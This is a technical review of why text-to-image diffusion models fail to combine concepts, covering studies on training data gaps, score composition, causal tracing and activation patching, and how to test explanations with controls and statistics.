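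A combination can fail often just because each of its parts sometimes fails, as with the long prompts in GenEval 2. Suppose a model gets an object's shape, colour and size each right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, it gets all three right in about 51% of pictures (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51).

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) studied how this product changes during training. Each picture showed a circle or triangle that was red or blue and large or small. A short code replaced the caption, so no text encoder could mix up the concepts. They trained small diffusion models on large red circles and on pictures that differed from these in just one property, leaving out the other four combinations.

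The model learned the missing combinations in order of their distance from the training pictures, nearest first. It began to draw those with two changed properties correctly around the 20th pass through the data. The small blue triangle, which changes all three, suddenly started to come out right around the 40th. Probes on the model's pictures showed that shape and size were right early on, but the colour stayed red until late. Accuracy on the whole combination is the product of the accuracies on each property, so it stayed low until the model got the colour right.

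Okawa and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. If each of $n$ skills has a probability $p$ of being learned at each step, the chance that the model has all of them after $t$ steps is

$$P(n) = \big(1-(1-p)^t\big)^n$$

With $p = 0.05$, the chance of having one particular skill after 20 steps is 64%, but the chance of having three is 26%. After 60 steps, the figures are 95% and 87%.

The researchers scored each picture by multiplying the probabilities from three probes, so the product of the properties' success rates is partly built into the measurement. The product is still a useful baseline for diagnosis. If the combination succeeds about as often as the product predicts, the property with the lowest success rate is the one to investigate. The baseline needs each property's success rate from simpler prompts, because rates taken from the failed pictures would already include the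 effect of the combination.

In these experiments, the missing combinations always differed from a training picture by small steps. Okawa and colleagues also tried a harder case, where the code for "small" appeared only with triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles. Fine-tuning on one more kind of picture didn't fix this, and when the new pictures showed small circles, the model lost some of what it had learned about colour and shape. Someone who fine-tunes a finished model on a few pictures of blue bananas should therefore check what else has changed.

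### Abilities that the prompt doesn't reach

The third situation in the table can arise during ordinary training. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each, and then asked for small blue circles. They saved the model at many points in training and tried three ways of getting the picture:

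- the ordinary condition for "small" and "blue"
- an internal intervention, which added or subtracted the directions for those concepts in the model's activations
- "overprompting", which exaggerated the condition, for example by asking for a stronger blue than the one in the training pictures

With the ordinary condition, some of the five runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The other two methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps, but none of the three did before then.

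This suggests that the model first learns to vary size and colour separately and only later learns to respond to the matching input. In a patching experiment that supports this account, the researchers put the finished model's module for processing the condition into earlier versions of the model. The patched versions could draw small blue circles from the ordinary condition, starting at about the point in training when the interventions began to work. So the earlier versions mainly lacked the link from the input to an ability they already had.

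The same thing happened with photographs of faces, where the missing combination was a woman wearing a hat. After two million training steps, the model still couldn't produce it on request, but interventions did produce it. Park and colleagues propose that generative models in general have such hidden capabilities. Their evidence comes from small models with two or three concepts, so a large generator may have them too, but this would need testing.

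Overprompting is the easiest of these tests to adapt. In an open model, an investigator could lengthen the difference between the text vectors for "a blue banana" and "a banana" and generate again with the same seeds. As a control, the investigator should also lengthen a random difference by the same amount, because any large change can alter the banana's usual yellow.

### What the training data leave out

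A prompt could fail because a concept is rare in the training data, because the captions don't mention it, or because it always occurs together with another concept. In *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025) introduced each fault separately, using pictures of two overlapping shapes of different colours with captions such as "a red triangle behind a green square". Models trained on the full set, which had 1,000 pictures of each of 54 combinations, drew the requested combination more than 90% of the time.

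They compared prompting with steering, which adds a fixed vector inside the model. To find the vector, they took pictures of the target combination and adjusted the vector, but not the model's weights, until the model was as good as possible at removing noise from them. The table shows what happened when they added the vector to the encoded prompt:

| Fault in the training data | Prompting | Steering |
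|---|---|---|
| Fewer than about 1% of pictures contain a concept | falls sharply | usually falls less |
| No picture has a square in front | fails | succeeds more than half the time |
| In the back position, blue shapes are always circles and circles always blue | can't separate the two | separates them moderately well |
| Captions leave out a property | about chance for that property | somewhat better, but still poor |

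One per cent of this data set is about 540 pictures. The total number of pictures stayed the same, so the experiment doesn't show whether the share or the absolute number matters. The difference is large for a generator trained on billions of pictures, where one per cent would be tens of millions. The threshold also varies between experiments. In those by Okawa and colleagues, about ten large blue circles were enough for the model to start learning colour.

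Steering is an imperfect test of what a model can do, because its vector comes from pictures of the target and may supply information that training did not. But a fixed vector evidently can't add every missing ability. In the last row of the table, steering also used pictures of the target, yet it did little for properties missing from the captions. When the captions specified fewer than two of the four properties, average accuracy was below 30% even with steering.

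Captions therefore seem to affect what a model learns, as well as which words it attaches to what it has learned. Park and colleagues show how leaving a word out of captions can tie two concepts together. People rarely write "red strawberry", so a model may learn that redness is part of what "strawberry" means. To imitate this, they removed "red" from a growing share of the captions for red triangles, then asked the model for a blue triangle. The triangle was blue when the captions were complete, turned purple as the share grew, and came out red when none of those captions mentioned red. This is a plausible explanation for why models revert to the usual combination. When half of the captions lacked "red", overprompting produced blue triangles in every run after about 1,000 training steps, while ordinary prompting still failed in three of five runs after 2,000.

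Even small gaps in the conditions used for training can make a model fail at new combinations. In *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?*, Farid, Sahay and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion transformer on simple shapes and randomly left out each property from the condition 10% of the time. The model then failed to generate several combinations absent from training, even though the condition specified every property during generation. Replacing exact values with categories, such as "red" for a particular hue, also made success less reliable, and doing both gave the worst results. The pattern was the same with text prompts.

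Captions from the web omit far more than a tenth of what a picture shows, yet large generators can draw many unusual combinations. Farid and colleagues suggest this is probably because large data sets are varied. If strawberries appear in many settings and red appears on many objects, a model can learn to separate the two even if the captions don't cover every case. On that view, omissions do the most harm where the pictures vary least, as with bananas, which are nearly always yellow.

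Their other main finding is that MaskGIT, which chooses image tokens from a fixed list, did much worse on new combinations than models that predict continuous values. Changing only its output to continuous values brought most of the improvement. So two generators trained on the same pictures and captions could still differ in which combinations they can draw.

### New pairs of objects

Most of these studies combine properties of a single object. Generating a red cube beside a blue sphere is harder because the model also has to keep the two objects distinct. In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) trained models of about 90 million parameters on three tasks: colouring a sphere and a cube, placing one sphere at a given angle from another, and drawing between one and ten spheres.

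Two objects with ten possible colours each give 100 colour pairs. The researchers withheld 10, 30, 50 or 80 of these pairs from training, but kept every colour in the training data for both objects. The more pairs they withheld, the worse the model did on the missing ones. They also tested pairs of a colour and an angle, and of a colour and a number, in the same way. Performance declined least for colour pairs and most for pairs with an angle, with number pairs in between. More training pictures helped but didn't remove the decline.

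The kind of mistake differed too. Wrong colours were usually close to the right one, such as red or blue for purple, and wrong counts were usually off by one. Wrong angles had no clear pattern. If a model puts the cube in seemingly random places when the prompt asks for it on the left, the model may never have learned that relation separately from the objects in its training pictures.

In a further test with ten everyday objects, the models had to draw pairs that never occurred together in training. They often drew only one of the two. An omission can therefore come from a missing pair in the training data, and a fading attention map for one object may be a consequence of that. Investigators can help check this by pairing each object with a more familiar partner. If a violin appears beside a piano but not beside a tractor, the model can draw violins, and the pairing with the tractor is the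 likely problem.

Rare concepts caused less trouble than crowded scenes. When the training pictures included every individual concept, models coloured and placed two objects correctly more than 90% of the time, even when some options were much rarer than others. Adding objects lowered accuracy when there were only 10,000 training pictures, and confining the spheres to a grid made counting much easier. Jeong and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on about 1,500 captioned pictures. The model got better at placing objects but worse at counting them, and the training loss fell in both cases, so a falling loss does not show that a model is learning the combination.

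Crowding also affects large commercial generators. *SANEval* (2026) scored the colours of objects in prompts of increasing length. The score for Google's Imagen 4.0 Ultra fell from 0.66 with one object to 0.50 with more than ten, and Nano Banana's fell from 0.67 to 0.39. For shapes, Imagen 4.0 Ultra scored only 0.43 even with a single object, so a low shape score in a crowded scene is weak evidence of a problem with combination.

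Jeong and colleagues conclude that current diffusion models lack a mechanism for composing several objects. Their results show that the models they trained don't reliably learn one when many pairs are missing from the training data. Whether a model can learn one at all is partly a mathematical question that has a partial answer.

### Adding scores

The mathematics starts from the score. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of a picture $x$, the score is

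$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

It gives, for every pixel, the direction of change that makes the picture more likely. A diffusion model's noise prediction is an estimate of the score up to scale and sign, so anyone who can run the model can calculate with scores. To combine conditions $a$ and $b$, such as "a dog" and "a red hat", one can run the model separately with each and use

$$s(x\mid a) + s(x\mid b) - s(x)$$

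This corresponds to sampling from a distribution proportional to $p(x\mid a)\,p(x\mid b)/p(x)$. The usual justification is that, by Bayes' rule, $p(x\mid a,b)$ is proportional to the same expression if $a$ and $b$ are independent given the picture $x$.

Bradley, Nakkiran and colleagues (2025) show in *Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* that this justification fails for new combinations. Suppose every training picture contains one object, either in the lower left or in the upper right. A picture with both has probability zero under each condition, so the product is also zero. When they applied the formula to a model trained on such pictures, the model often produced no objects at all.

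Another definition of success is a projective composition, which is a distribution that matches each distribution being combined in the respect that matters. Here, the lower left of the picture should look as it does under $a$, and the upper right as it does under $b$. Adding scores achieves this if each condition controls its own set of pixels and those pixels are independent of the rest, which follow a common background distribution. The subtracted term must then be the score of the background, here an empty scene, rather than the score of all training pictures. With that change, the same kind of model could draw several objects at once.

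A picture with two pixels shows why the separation matters. Let each distribution be a bell curve with variance 1 in both pixels, so that its score is its mean minus $x$. The background has mean (0, 0), condition $a$ has mean (3, 0) and condition $b$ has mean (0, 2). Then

$$\big[(3,0)-x\big] + \big[(0,2)-x\big] - \big[(0,0)-x\big] = (3,2)-x$$

This is the score of a distribution with mean (3, 2), which contains both changes. If $b$ instead had mean (−3, 0), both conditions would control the first pixel, the result would have mean (0, 0), and neither change would appear.

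Conditions such as "oil painting" affect every pixel, so they can be separate from other conditions only in some space of features. Bradley and colleagues prove that if such a space exists, the formula still describes the right distribution, even if nobody knows what the space is. But the usual denoising process may fail to sample from that distribution. In SDXL, adding the scores for "photo of a dog" and "photo, with red hat" gave a dog in a red hat. Adding the scores for a dog and a horse, which conflict because each describes the main subject, gave an odd result.

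Adding scores could be another intervention for the table at the start of this section. If the joint prompt fails but adding the scores from separate runs for "a red cube on the left" and "a blue sphere on the right" produces a correct picture, the image model can draw the scene. The joint prompt is then probably the obstacle. If the sum fails too, the reason may just be that the two conditions are not independent.

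### One model, many conditions

An ordinary generator receives all its conditions at once, so it would have to learn the separation by itself. Bradley (2025), in *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion*, works out what that would look like inside the model. Suppose the pixels divide into regions $M_1, M_2, \dots$, each with its own condition, and the regions are independent:

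$$p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_k) = p(x_{\text{rest}})\prod_{j=1}^{k} p(x_{M_j}\mid c_j)$$

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. When we differentiate with respect to one pixel $x_i$ in region $M_j$, every term without that pixel drops out:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\log p(x\mid c_1,\dots,c_k) = \frac{\partial}{\partial x_i}\log p(x_{M_j}\mid c_j)$$

The score in each region depends only on that region's pixels and its own condition. Adding noise to each pixel independently doesn't change this, so it holds at every denoising step. Bradley calls scores of this form local conditional scores. She also proves the converse, that a model with such scores generates a distribution made of independent parts. Local conditional scores would explain how a model can go beyond its training, because the calculation for one region is the same whether the picture has three objects or seven.

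Bradley tested the idea on CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes with simple objects. The models received the locations where objects should appear, in one of three ways. The table gives the largest number of locations up to which a model at least sometimes succeeded:

| Locations given in training | Trained on 1 object | Trained on 1 to 3 | Trained on 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid marking every object | 1 | 7 | 10 |
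| Grid marking one object, chosen at random | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| List of every object's coordinates | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Grid marking one object, locality enforced | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The first and third models had the same pictures and information about them, but only the first went far beyond three objects. A grid lines up each condition with the part of the picture it concerns, while with a list the network has to determine where each entry applies. A text prompt is more like the list, which may be one reason prompts with many objects are hard.

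Measurements inside the models matched the theory. In the first model, each region responded mainly to nearby conditions at high noise levels, when the layout forms. In the other two, regions either did not respond to the conditions or responded to distant ones. The strongest evidence is in the last row of the table. Bradley changed the second model's architecture to force its scores to be local, and the model's limit rose from 2 to 9 with the same training data. However, the criterion for success was lenient, and the locations specified exactly which pixels each condition concerned.

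SDXL has no such help. Bradley gave it a prompt describing a dog, a horse and a cat from left to right. She then replaced one word's vector at a time with padding and measured how much the score changed at different pixels. Each pixel depended mostly on its neighbours, especially at low noise, but each word had almost the same influence everywhere, with "dog" affecting the right of the picture about as much as the left. SDXL also rarely placed all three animals correctly. The test may miss some of each word's influence, because CLIP's later tokens, including the end marker, also contain information about the animals.

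Bradley looked for separation among SDXL's internal features using 24 prompts for animals, art styles, foods and accessories. For each prompt, she measured how the internal vectors differed from those for an empty prompt at the highest noise level. If two concepts use independent features, these differences should be at right angles, with a cosine similarity of 0. The similarities were 0.27 to 0.33 for concepts from different categories and 0.41 to 0.47 for concepts from the same category.

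Bradley treats the gap as quantitative evidence of local scores in feature space. The evidence is modest, because a similarity of 0.3 is well above 0, and even 0 would not prove independence. The ratio between the two kinds of similarity was 1.4 to 1.6 for the features and 1.42 for the pixels, so the features were hardly more separate than the pixels. The numbers do fit the pattern of successes and failures, since an animal and a style overlap less than two animals do, and SDXL combines an animal with a style more reliably.

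### A tea cup of iced coke

Two concepts can also fail to combine because a third one interferes. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2024) asked image generators for "a tea cup of iced coke" and got iced coke in a glass, which the prompt never mentions. Their explanation is that iced coke usually appears in a glass in the training pictures, so asking for iced coke also produces a glass, which replaces the tea cup.

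To find more cases, they had GPT-3.5 suggest pairs such as a drink and an unsuitable container, or an animal and the wrong habitat. They made 20 pictures for each of 499 pairs and checked them by hand. For 272 pairs, none of the 20 pictures was correct. They attributed 173 of these failures to an intruding third concept and used those 173 pairs in their main experiment.

The remedy changes only when SDXL receives each part of the prompt. SDXL first receives the concept it tends to leave out, here the tea cup, and gets the full prompt after some steps. An automatic score helps choose when to switch. With this method, more than half of the 173 pairs gave at least one correct picture in 20.

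Some of that improvement may be luck, because the researchers chose pairs that had failed 20 times in a row. A pair with a true success rate of 5% would fail that many times in a row 36% of the time, and a second batch of 20 would contain at least one success 64% of the time. But luck can't explain the few pairs that went from no correct pictures to 16 or more. Attend-and-Excite, which strengthens attention to neglected words, was also tested on a new set of pictures, so luck could have improved its results too, but it helped little.

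SDXL must already have been able to draw the combination for the pairs that clearly improved, so they belong in the last row of the table of situations. The tea cup has to be in the image before "iced coke" leads the model to draw a glass. This agrees with the evidence that early steps determine the main shapes.

The experiment doesn't establish the cause in the data, because Zhao and colleagues didn't count how often iced coke appears in glasses. *Dominant vs. Dominated* (2025) investigates another possible cause, that one concept crowds out another because its training pictures all look alike. Iced coke could both rarely appear in glasses and have pictures that look alike. Separating the two explanations would require pairs of concepts that rarely occur together but differ in how uniform their pictures are.

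In July 2024, Zhao and colleagues tried the prompt again on newer models. Midjourney, Stable Diffusion 3 and DALL-E 3 still did badly with the plain wording. DALL-E 3 did better when GPT-4 wrote a more elaborate prompt.

### When the training data are secret

Most of these explanations depend on what was in the training data, which outsiders can't inspect. SDXL's developers, for example, haven't disclosed its training data, so nobody else can establish whether a combination was missing, how often two concepts occurred together or what the captions left out. A correct picture of a cat eating sushi doesn't prove that the model combined the two concepts by itself, because the training data may have included such a picture.

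Public collections are an imperfect substitute. Jeong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 was better at drawing a given number of objects when that number was common in the captions of LAION-2B, a large public data set. But larger numbers are both rarer and harder to draw, and when the researchers controlled the data in their experiments, crowding mattered more than rarity. Without that control, they would probably have wrongly attributed the difference to rarity.

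The check is more reliable when the model's training data is known. Bradley repeated the feature analysis on a Matryoshka diffusion model trained on a known set of Flickr photographs and got similar ratios, from 1.49 to 1.68. That model could draw a cow jumping over a candlestick, which was not in its training data. This shows that such a model can produce a new combination, but it doesn't show that SDXL did so in any particular picture.

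With closed generators, researchers can't steer the internal vectors either, so they often can't tell whether the model never learned a combination or the prompt failed to elicit it. The main test left is rewording the prompt. If a longer description of the tea cup produces the right picture with several seeds, the model can draw it. If every wording fails, either explanation could still be true.

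## Judging whether an explanation is right

Investigators who can look inside an open model rarely lack explanations. One might be that the sphere comes out red because the text encoder mixed "red" into the vector at "sphere". Attention maps, features and patches all turn up something in most failed pictures, so an explanation needs to pass tests that a wrong one would probably fail:

- It should predict failures that the investigator hasn't seen yet. With a causal encoder, this explanation predicts fewer red spheres for "a blue sphere and a red cube", because the vector at "sphere" can't contain a later word.
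- Changing the suspected part should change the picture.
- That change should work better than a control, such as a random change of the same size.
- The rest of the picture should survive. A patch that turns the whole scene blue hasn't explained the sphere.

Predictions can be about seeds as well as prompts. The encoder produces the same vectors for every seed, so a fault there can explain a high failure rate but not why one seed fails and another succeeds. An explanation based on overlapping attention maps in the early steps can predict the outcome for each seed. If 30 of 50 seeds fail, always predicting failure is right 60% of the time, so the explanation has to be more accurate than that on new seeds.

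### A worked example

The counts in this example are invented. The prompt "A red cube and a blue sphere" gives a red sphere with 30 of 50 seeds. The investigator replaces the vector at "sphere" with one from a prompt without the cube and runs all 50 seeds again. As a control, the investigator does a third set of runs with the original vector moved the same distance in a random direction.

| Patch | Failures repaired | Successes broken | Failures left |
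|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Random | 6 | 4 | 28 |

Because each seed appears in every set of runs, the exact McNemar test is suitable. It uses only the seeds whose result changed. If a patch had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to be a repair or a breakage, like a coin toss. With $n$ changed seeds and $k$ as the smaller of the two counts,

$$p = 2\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\frac{1}{2^n}$$

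The targeted patch changed 22 seeds and broke 2 of them, which gives $p \approx 0.0001$. The random patch changed 10 seeds and broke 4 of them, which gives $p \approx 0.75$.

A significant result for the targeted patch and a non-significant one for the random patch don't show that the targeted patch is better. To test that, the investigator should compare the two patches seed by seed. The targeted patch produced 16 more blue spheres than the random one. Even in the least favourable case, where 24 seeds succeed only with the targeted patch and 8 only with the random one, $p$ is about 0.007.

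For this prompt, the new vector lowers the failure rate, and by more than this random change does. Testing a few more random directions would show whether this one was typical. The counts cover only the sphere's colour on this prompt, so they don't show whether the patch works on other prompts or leaves the cube unchanged. They also don't explain why 10 of the original failures remain or show whether the old vector caused the failures.

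### Choosing a harder control

A random direction can be easy to beat. A change that someone might reasonably have tried instead is a harder control. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) compared several such changes in FLUX.1 schnell, using prompts such as "a white stop sign", which often produces a red sign.

They first traced what activates the model's "red" feature by training transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP layer's output from its input. MLP layers are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. Transcoders let them calculate how much each earlier feature raised or lowered a later one. In the stop-sign prompt, features at the words "stop sign" raised "red", while features for "white" lowered it. This is an early example of the circuit analysis that Lin and colleagues had called an open problem for multimodal models.

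The researchers then suppressed "red" along with three other features, varying only how they chose the three. One annotator, who didn't know which method had produced each picture, labelled 30 seeds for each of eight prompts:

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Still red | Object destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2% | 62.9% | 0.8% |
| "Red" only | 56.2% | 43.8% | 0.0% |
| "Red" and the three most active on the prompt | 64.2% | 35.4% | 0.4% |
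| "Red" and the three that differ most from a neutral prompt | 23.3% | 0.8% | 75.8% |
| "Red" and the three most often active alongside it | 76.7% | 1.7% | 21.7% |
| "Red" and three from the trace | 82.1% | 4.2% | 13.8% |

Counting only red objects would have favoured the fourth method, which destroyed the object in three-quarters of the pictures. The traced features gave the requested colour most often, but their lead over the features that are usually active alongside "red" isn't statistically significant. They also destroyed fewer objects than those features, and all but about three of the destroyed objects came from one prompt, "A blue strawberry on a white plate", where the strawberry was destroyed with all 30 seeds.

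Five of the eight prompts were new. That matters because Mazur and colleagues found their examples by inspecting roughly 2,000 features and 150 traces, and a search that wide will turn up some patterns by chance.

The traces also suggested when an intervention should work. On average, the text's share of the traced influence fell from 90% at the first of four denoising steps to 5% at the last, so changes to text features should matter only early. In a test with 36 pictures of cats, suppressing the text features for "cat" removed the cat from 72% of the pictures when done in the first two steps and from none when done in the last two.

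### Why a repair doesn't identify the cause

Even an activation patch that outperforms every control may be compensating for a fault elsewhere. In the worked example, the real fault might be that the sphere's image patches attend too little to "blue". A replacement vector at "sphere" that happens to encode blue more strongly than the original could make up for this, even though nothing was wrong with the original. Similarly, strengthening a word can restore a missing object, whatever made it disappear.

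It helps to run the test in reverse and put the suspected fault into a prompt that works. If the model usually draws "a green cube and a blue sphere" correctly, the investigator can insert the "sphere" vector from the red-cube prompt. If spheres then turn red, that vector is enough to cause the failure.

Mazur and colleagues ran a rougher version of this test. When they traced a "blue" feature for "a red apple and a blue cup", they found weak contributions from "red" features. Amplifying these on 16 similar prompts turned the blue object red in 25% of pictures, but turned the surroundings red in 62.5%. The features can evidently produce the failure, but strongly amplifying any "red" feature might do the same. The test therefore needs other "red" features as a control.

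### Locating a fact and editing it

Experiments on language models provide clear evidence that finding where information is stored and finding where to change it are different problems. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used causal tracing to locate 652 facts that GPT-J could complete correctly. For a prompt asking which city the Space Needle is in, the model normally gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. Adding noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researchers then restore the original vectors in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measure how much of the probability returns.

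If tracing shows where to edit a fact, edits at the layers it identifies should work best. One test of this used ROME, a method that writes a new fact into the weights of one layer. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well the edit worked, and adding the tracing results raised that to only 94.8%. ROME worked well at almost every layer tested, including layers where tracing found little sign of the fact.

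Hase and colleagues suggest that a fact could be stored in many layers even if the model uses only some of them, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They still consider tracing informative about where a model carries a fact. By the same reasoning, a successful patch at "sphere" shows that the colour can be changed there, but not that the error began there.

Simple controls can miss this problem. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, used probes to select the 16 attention heads, out of 1,024 in the language model Alpaca-7B, that best distinguished true answers from false ones. Adding a "truthful" direction to those heads made the model's answers more truthful, while doing the same at random heads often had no noticeable effect. But that direction was only a rough estimate, and when they trained the best edit they could for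 each set of heads, the random heads often did just as well. They also edited 24 heads one at a time. Five were each about as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, and none of the five had scored well with the probes.

The random patch in the worked example tests whether the contents of the new vector matter, but not whether the location does. To test the location, the investigator would have to search equally hard for a good patch somewhere else, such as at "cube". If that patch also repairs 20 failures, the experiment gives no reason to think the fault is at "sphere".

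### Causal tracing in image models

Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, applied causal tracing to early Stable Diffusion. They added noise to the vector for a word such as an artist's name, then restored one layer at a time using values from a run without the noise. In the U-Net, many layers could bring the attribute back, and the set of layers varied between styles, colours, objects and actions. In the CLIP text encoder, only the first attention layer at the last token of the subject could do so.

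Here tracing did predict where to edit. Changing the weights of that first layer removed artists' styles and particular objects, while the same edit in the other eleven layers didn't work. This fits what Hong and colleagues later found, that an attribute has to reach other tokens in CLIP's first layer to have its full effect.

In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found such a location again in Stable Diffusion 2.1, but not in the later models SDXL and DeepFloyd. They concluded that it exists only in models whose only text encoder is a single CLIP encoder.

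LocoGen uses a different test to find the layers that control an attribute. It gives a few neighbouring cross-attention layers a prompt without the attribute, such as "a painting" in place of "Van Gogh", while the other layers receive the original. If the attribute disappears, those few layers control it. Three of SDXL's 70 cross-attention layers were enough to control style. Two were enough in Stable Diffusion 1.5, even though the 2023 tracing had found its cross-attention layers largely unimportant. The two results are compatible because tracing measures whether a layer can restore an attribute by itself, while LocoGen measures whether the attribute still appears when certain layers don't receive it.

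Finding the layers that control an attribute doesn't guarantee that editing them will work. In DeepFloyd, LocoGen found such layers, though they varied with the prompt, and editing their weights didn't work well. Basu and colleagues blame the model's T5 encoder. Their edit relied on the subject's last token, but T5 also puts information about the subject into later tokens.

Diffusion transformers also differ in where they store concepts. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) scored each block by how much a concept's tokens contributed to the image patches, counting value vectors as well as attention weights. They then gave the highest-scoring blocks a prompt without the concept. Concepts were concentrated in a few blocks in SANA but more spread out in PixArt-α. In FLUX, removing copyrighted characters took fewer blocks than removing animals.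 Fine-tuning five of PixArt-α's 28 blocks removed an artist's style about as well as fine-tuning all of them, with less harm to related concepts. This comparison doesn't show whether five other blocks would have worked as well.

More recent work has the same aim. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traced gender and race stereotypes in FLUX.1 dev and Stable Diffusion 3 to a few layers. *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models* (2026) addresses the same question in generators that don't use denoising.

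The Stable Diffusion and diffusion-transformer studies mostly locate single concepts, such as a style, a landmark or one coloured object. They don't show where a model assigns a colour to one object rather than another. Causal tracing also needs a successful picture to restore. In 2023, Basu and colleagues set aside prompts about counts and viewpoints because Stable Diffusion often got them wrong. To trace a failing prompt, an investigator needs a closely related prompt that works with the same seed.

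### Patches that open an unused pathway

A patch can also change the output through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when a patch replaces only one direction of a vector. Let $a$ and $b$ be the vectors from two runs and $v$ a direction of length 1. Patching $b$ along $v$ gives

$$b' = b + (v\cdot a - v\cdot b)\,v$$

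Suppose the vectors have two coordinates. The first differs between the runs, but no later layer uses it. The second would turn the sphere blue if it were positive, but it is zero in both runs. Let $a$ = (2, 0) come from a run with a blue sphere and $b$ = (−2, 0) from a run with a red one. Replacing $b$ with the whole of $a$ leaves the second coordinate at zero and the sphere red, so these vectors don't carry the colour difference between the runs. Patching along $v$ = (0.71, 0.71) still turns the sphere blue, because it gives $b'$ = (0, 2), and this could wrongly suggest that $v$ carries the colour.

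Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in language models and argue that they are probably common in MLP layers. The same mechanism could explain why ROME can edit a fact in a layer that doesn't store it. They don't reject patching altogether. In one task, they also found a direction that the model does use and confirmed it with further experiments.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues disputed this account in a 2024 reply, arguing that even sensible explanations can meet the definition of an illusion, and that the practical examples resulted from how the patches were trained and evaluated. Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to use a direction. Another reading of the example is that (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) both carry the colour and normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues discuss this reading but find it implausible that so many layers would contain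 pairs that cancel exactly.

Whichever side is right, the example suggests patching the whole vector as well. If patching the single direction has the expected effect but patching the whole vector does not, the model may not normally use that route. This concern applies mainly to methods that change one direction, such as a feature, and less to tests that swap whole text vectors.

### Unused information and biased graders

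In the same example, a probe could tell the two runs apart perfectly from the first coordinate, even though nothing later in the model uses it. Something similar happens in FLUX.1 schnell with the prompt "a room without a cat". Mazur and colleagues found text features for emptiness that were active on "without", yet the cat was absent from only 8.75% of pictures. Amplifying those features raised the share to 12.5%, while suppressing the features for "cat" removed the cat from all 80 pictures. A probe for "without" might well succeed, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the model had used the word.

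The grader can also cause errors, especially if it resembles the generator. In their 2023 tracing study, Basu and colleagues scored pictures with CLIPScore, and Stable Diffusion's text encoder is also a CLIP model. If CLIP gives two captions nearly the same vector, the generator may draw the wrong one and CLIPScore may still rate the picture highly. The researchers set their thresholds using human ratings of ten prompts per attribute, which only partly guards against this problem.

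Vision-language models can also share a generator's learned associations. Mazur and colleagues had one regrade the pictures that people had labelled, and the results were similar in most experiments. The main exception was an experiment on baseball bats that suppressed features for related words such as "glove", which usually turned the bat into a plain stick. People no longer recognised a bat in 114 pictures of stick-like objects, but the model labelled 53 of them as clear bats. The intervention had the intended effect in 37.5% of pictures by the model's labels and 87.5% by people's. The model may label a stick as a bat because of learned associations, much as a generator draws a banana yellow.

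In the colour experiment, the traced features destroyed fewer objects than the features that are usually active alongside "red". The difference was 7.9 points in the annotator's labels but only 2.5 in the vision-language model's, and the smaller difference isn't statistically significant. The researchers then repeated the experiment on two other image models, with the same vision-language model as the only grader, and the gap was much wider. Among pictures that had originally come out in the usual colour, the traced features destroyed the object in 7.2% with FLUX.1 dev, compared with 31.3% for the other set. With Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the figures were 33.3% and 57.6%. The traced features did less damage in all three image models, but the size of the advantage is uncertain, and people checked the labels only for FLUX.1 schnell.

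### Several causes at once

Testing one part at a time can miss causes that work together. Mazur and colleagues tried to make the apple blue in images generated from the prompt "a red apple on a wooden table". Suppressing the "red" features mostly gave green apples, and amplifying the "blue" features had no visible effect. Doing both gave a blue apple with three of five random seeds. Anyone who tested only the "blue" features would have concluded that they didn't matter.

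To divide the credit between two parts, an investigator can patch neither, each one alone, and both. Suppose that in the worked example a second patch stops the sphere's patches from attending to "red". These counts are also invented:

| Patches | Blue spheres out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20 |
| Encoder vector only | 38 |
| Attention only | 24 |
| Both | 48 |

The encoder patch alone adds 18 blue spheres and the attention patch alone adds 4, for a total of 22. Applied together, the patches add 28, so 6 depend on combining them. The encoder patch adds 18 when applied first and 24 when applied second, an average of 21. The attention patch adds 4 when applied first and 10 when applied second, an average of 7. These averages, called Shapley values, add up to 28 and divide the credit for the repair between the patches. But a repair can still work by compensating for a fault elsewhere.

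Parts can also duplicate each other. If either of two routes can make the sphere red, blocking one changes nothing, and the sphere turns blue only when both are blocked. Other parts may add nothing. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports that patching two attention layers together had no more effect than patching one of them alone, and concludes that the other layer carried no additional information. That conclusion also requires patching the other layer alone, because if it had the same effect by itself, the two layers would be duplicates.

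Totals can hide differences between seeds. If the encoder patch repairs one group of seeds and the attention patch another, the failures may have two separate causes rather than one combined cause. Mazur and colleagues saw such a difference with the apple and the cup. The stray "red" features appeared in the trace for "blue" with only three of five seeds. Amplifying them turned the cup red with those three seeds, but coloured the background and left the cup blue with the other two.
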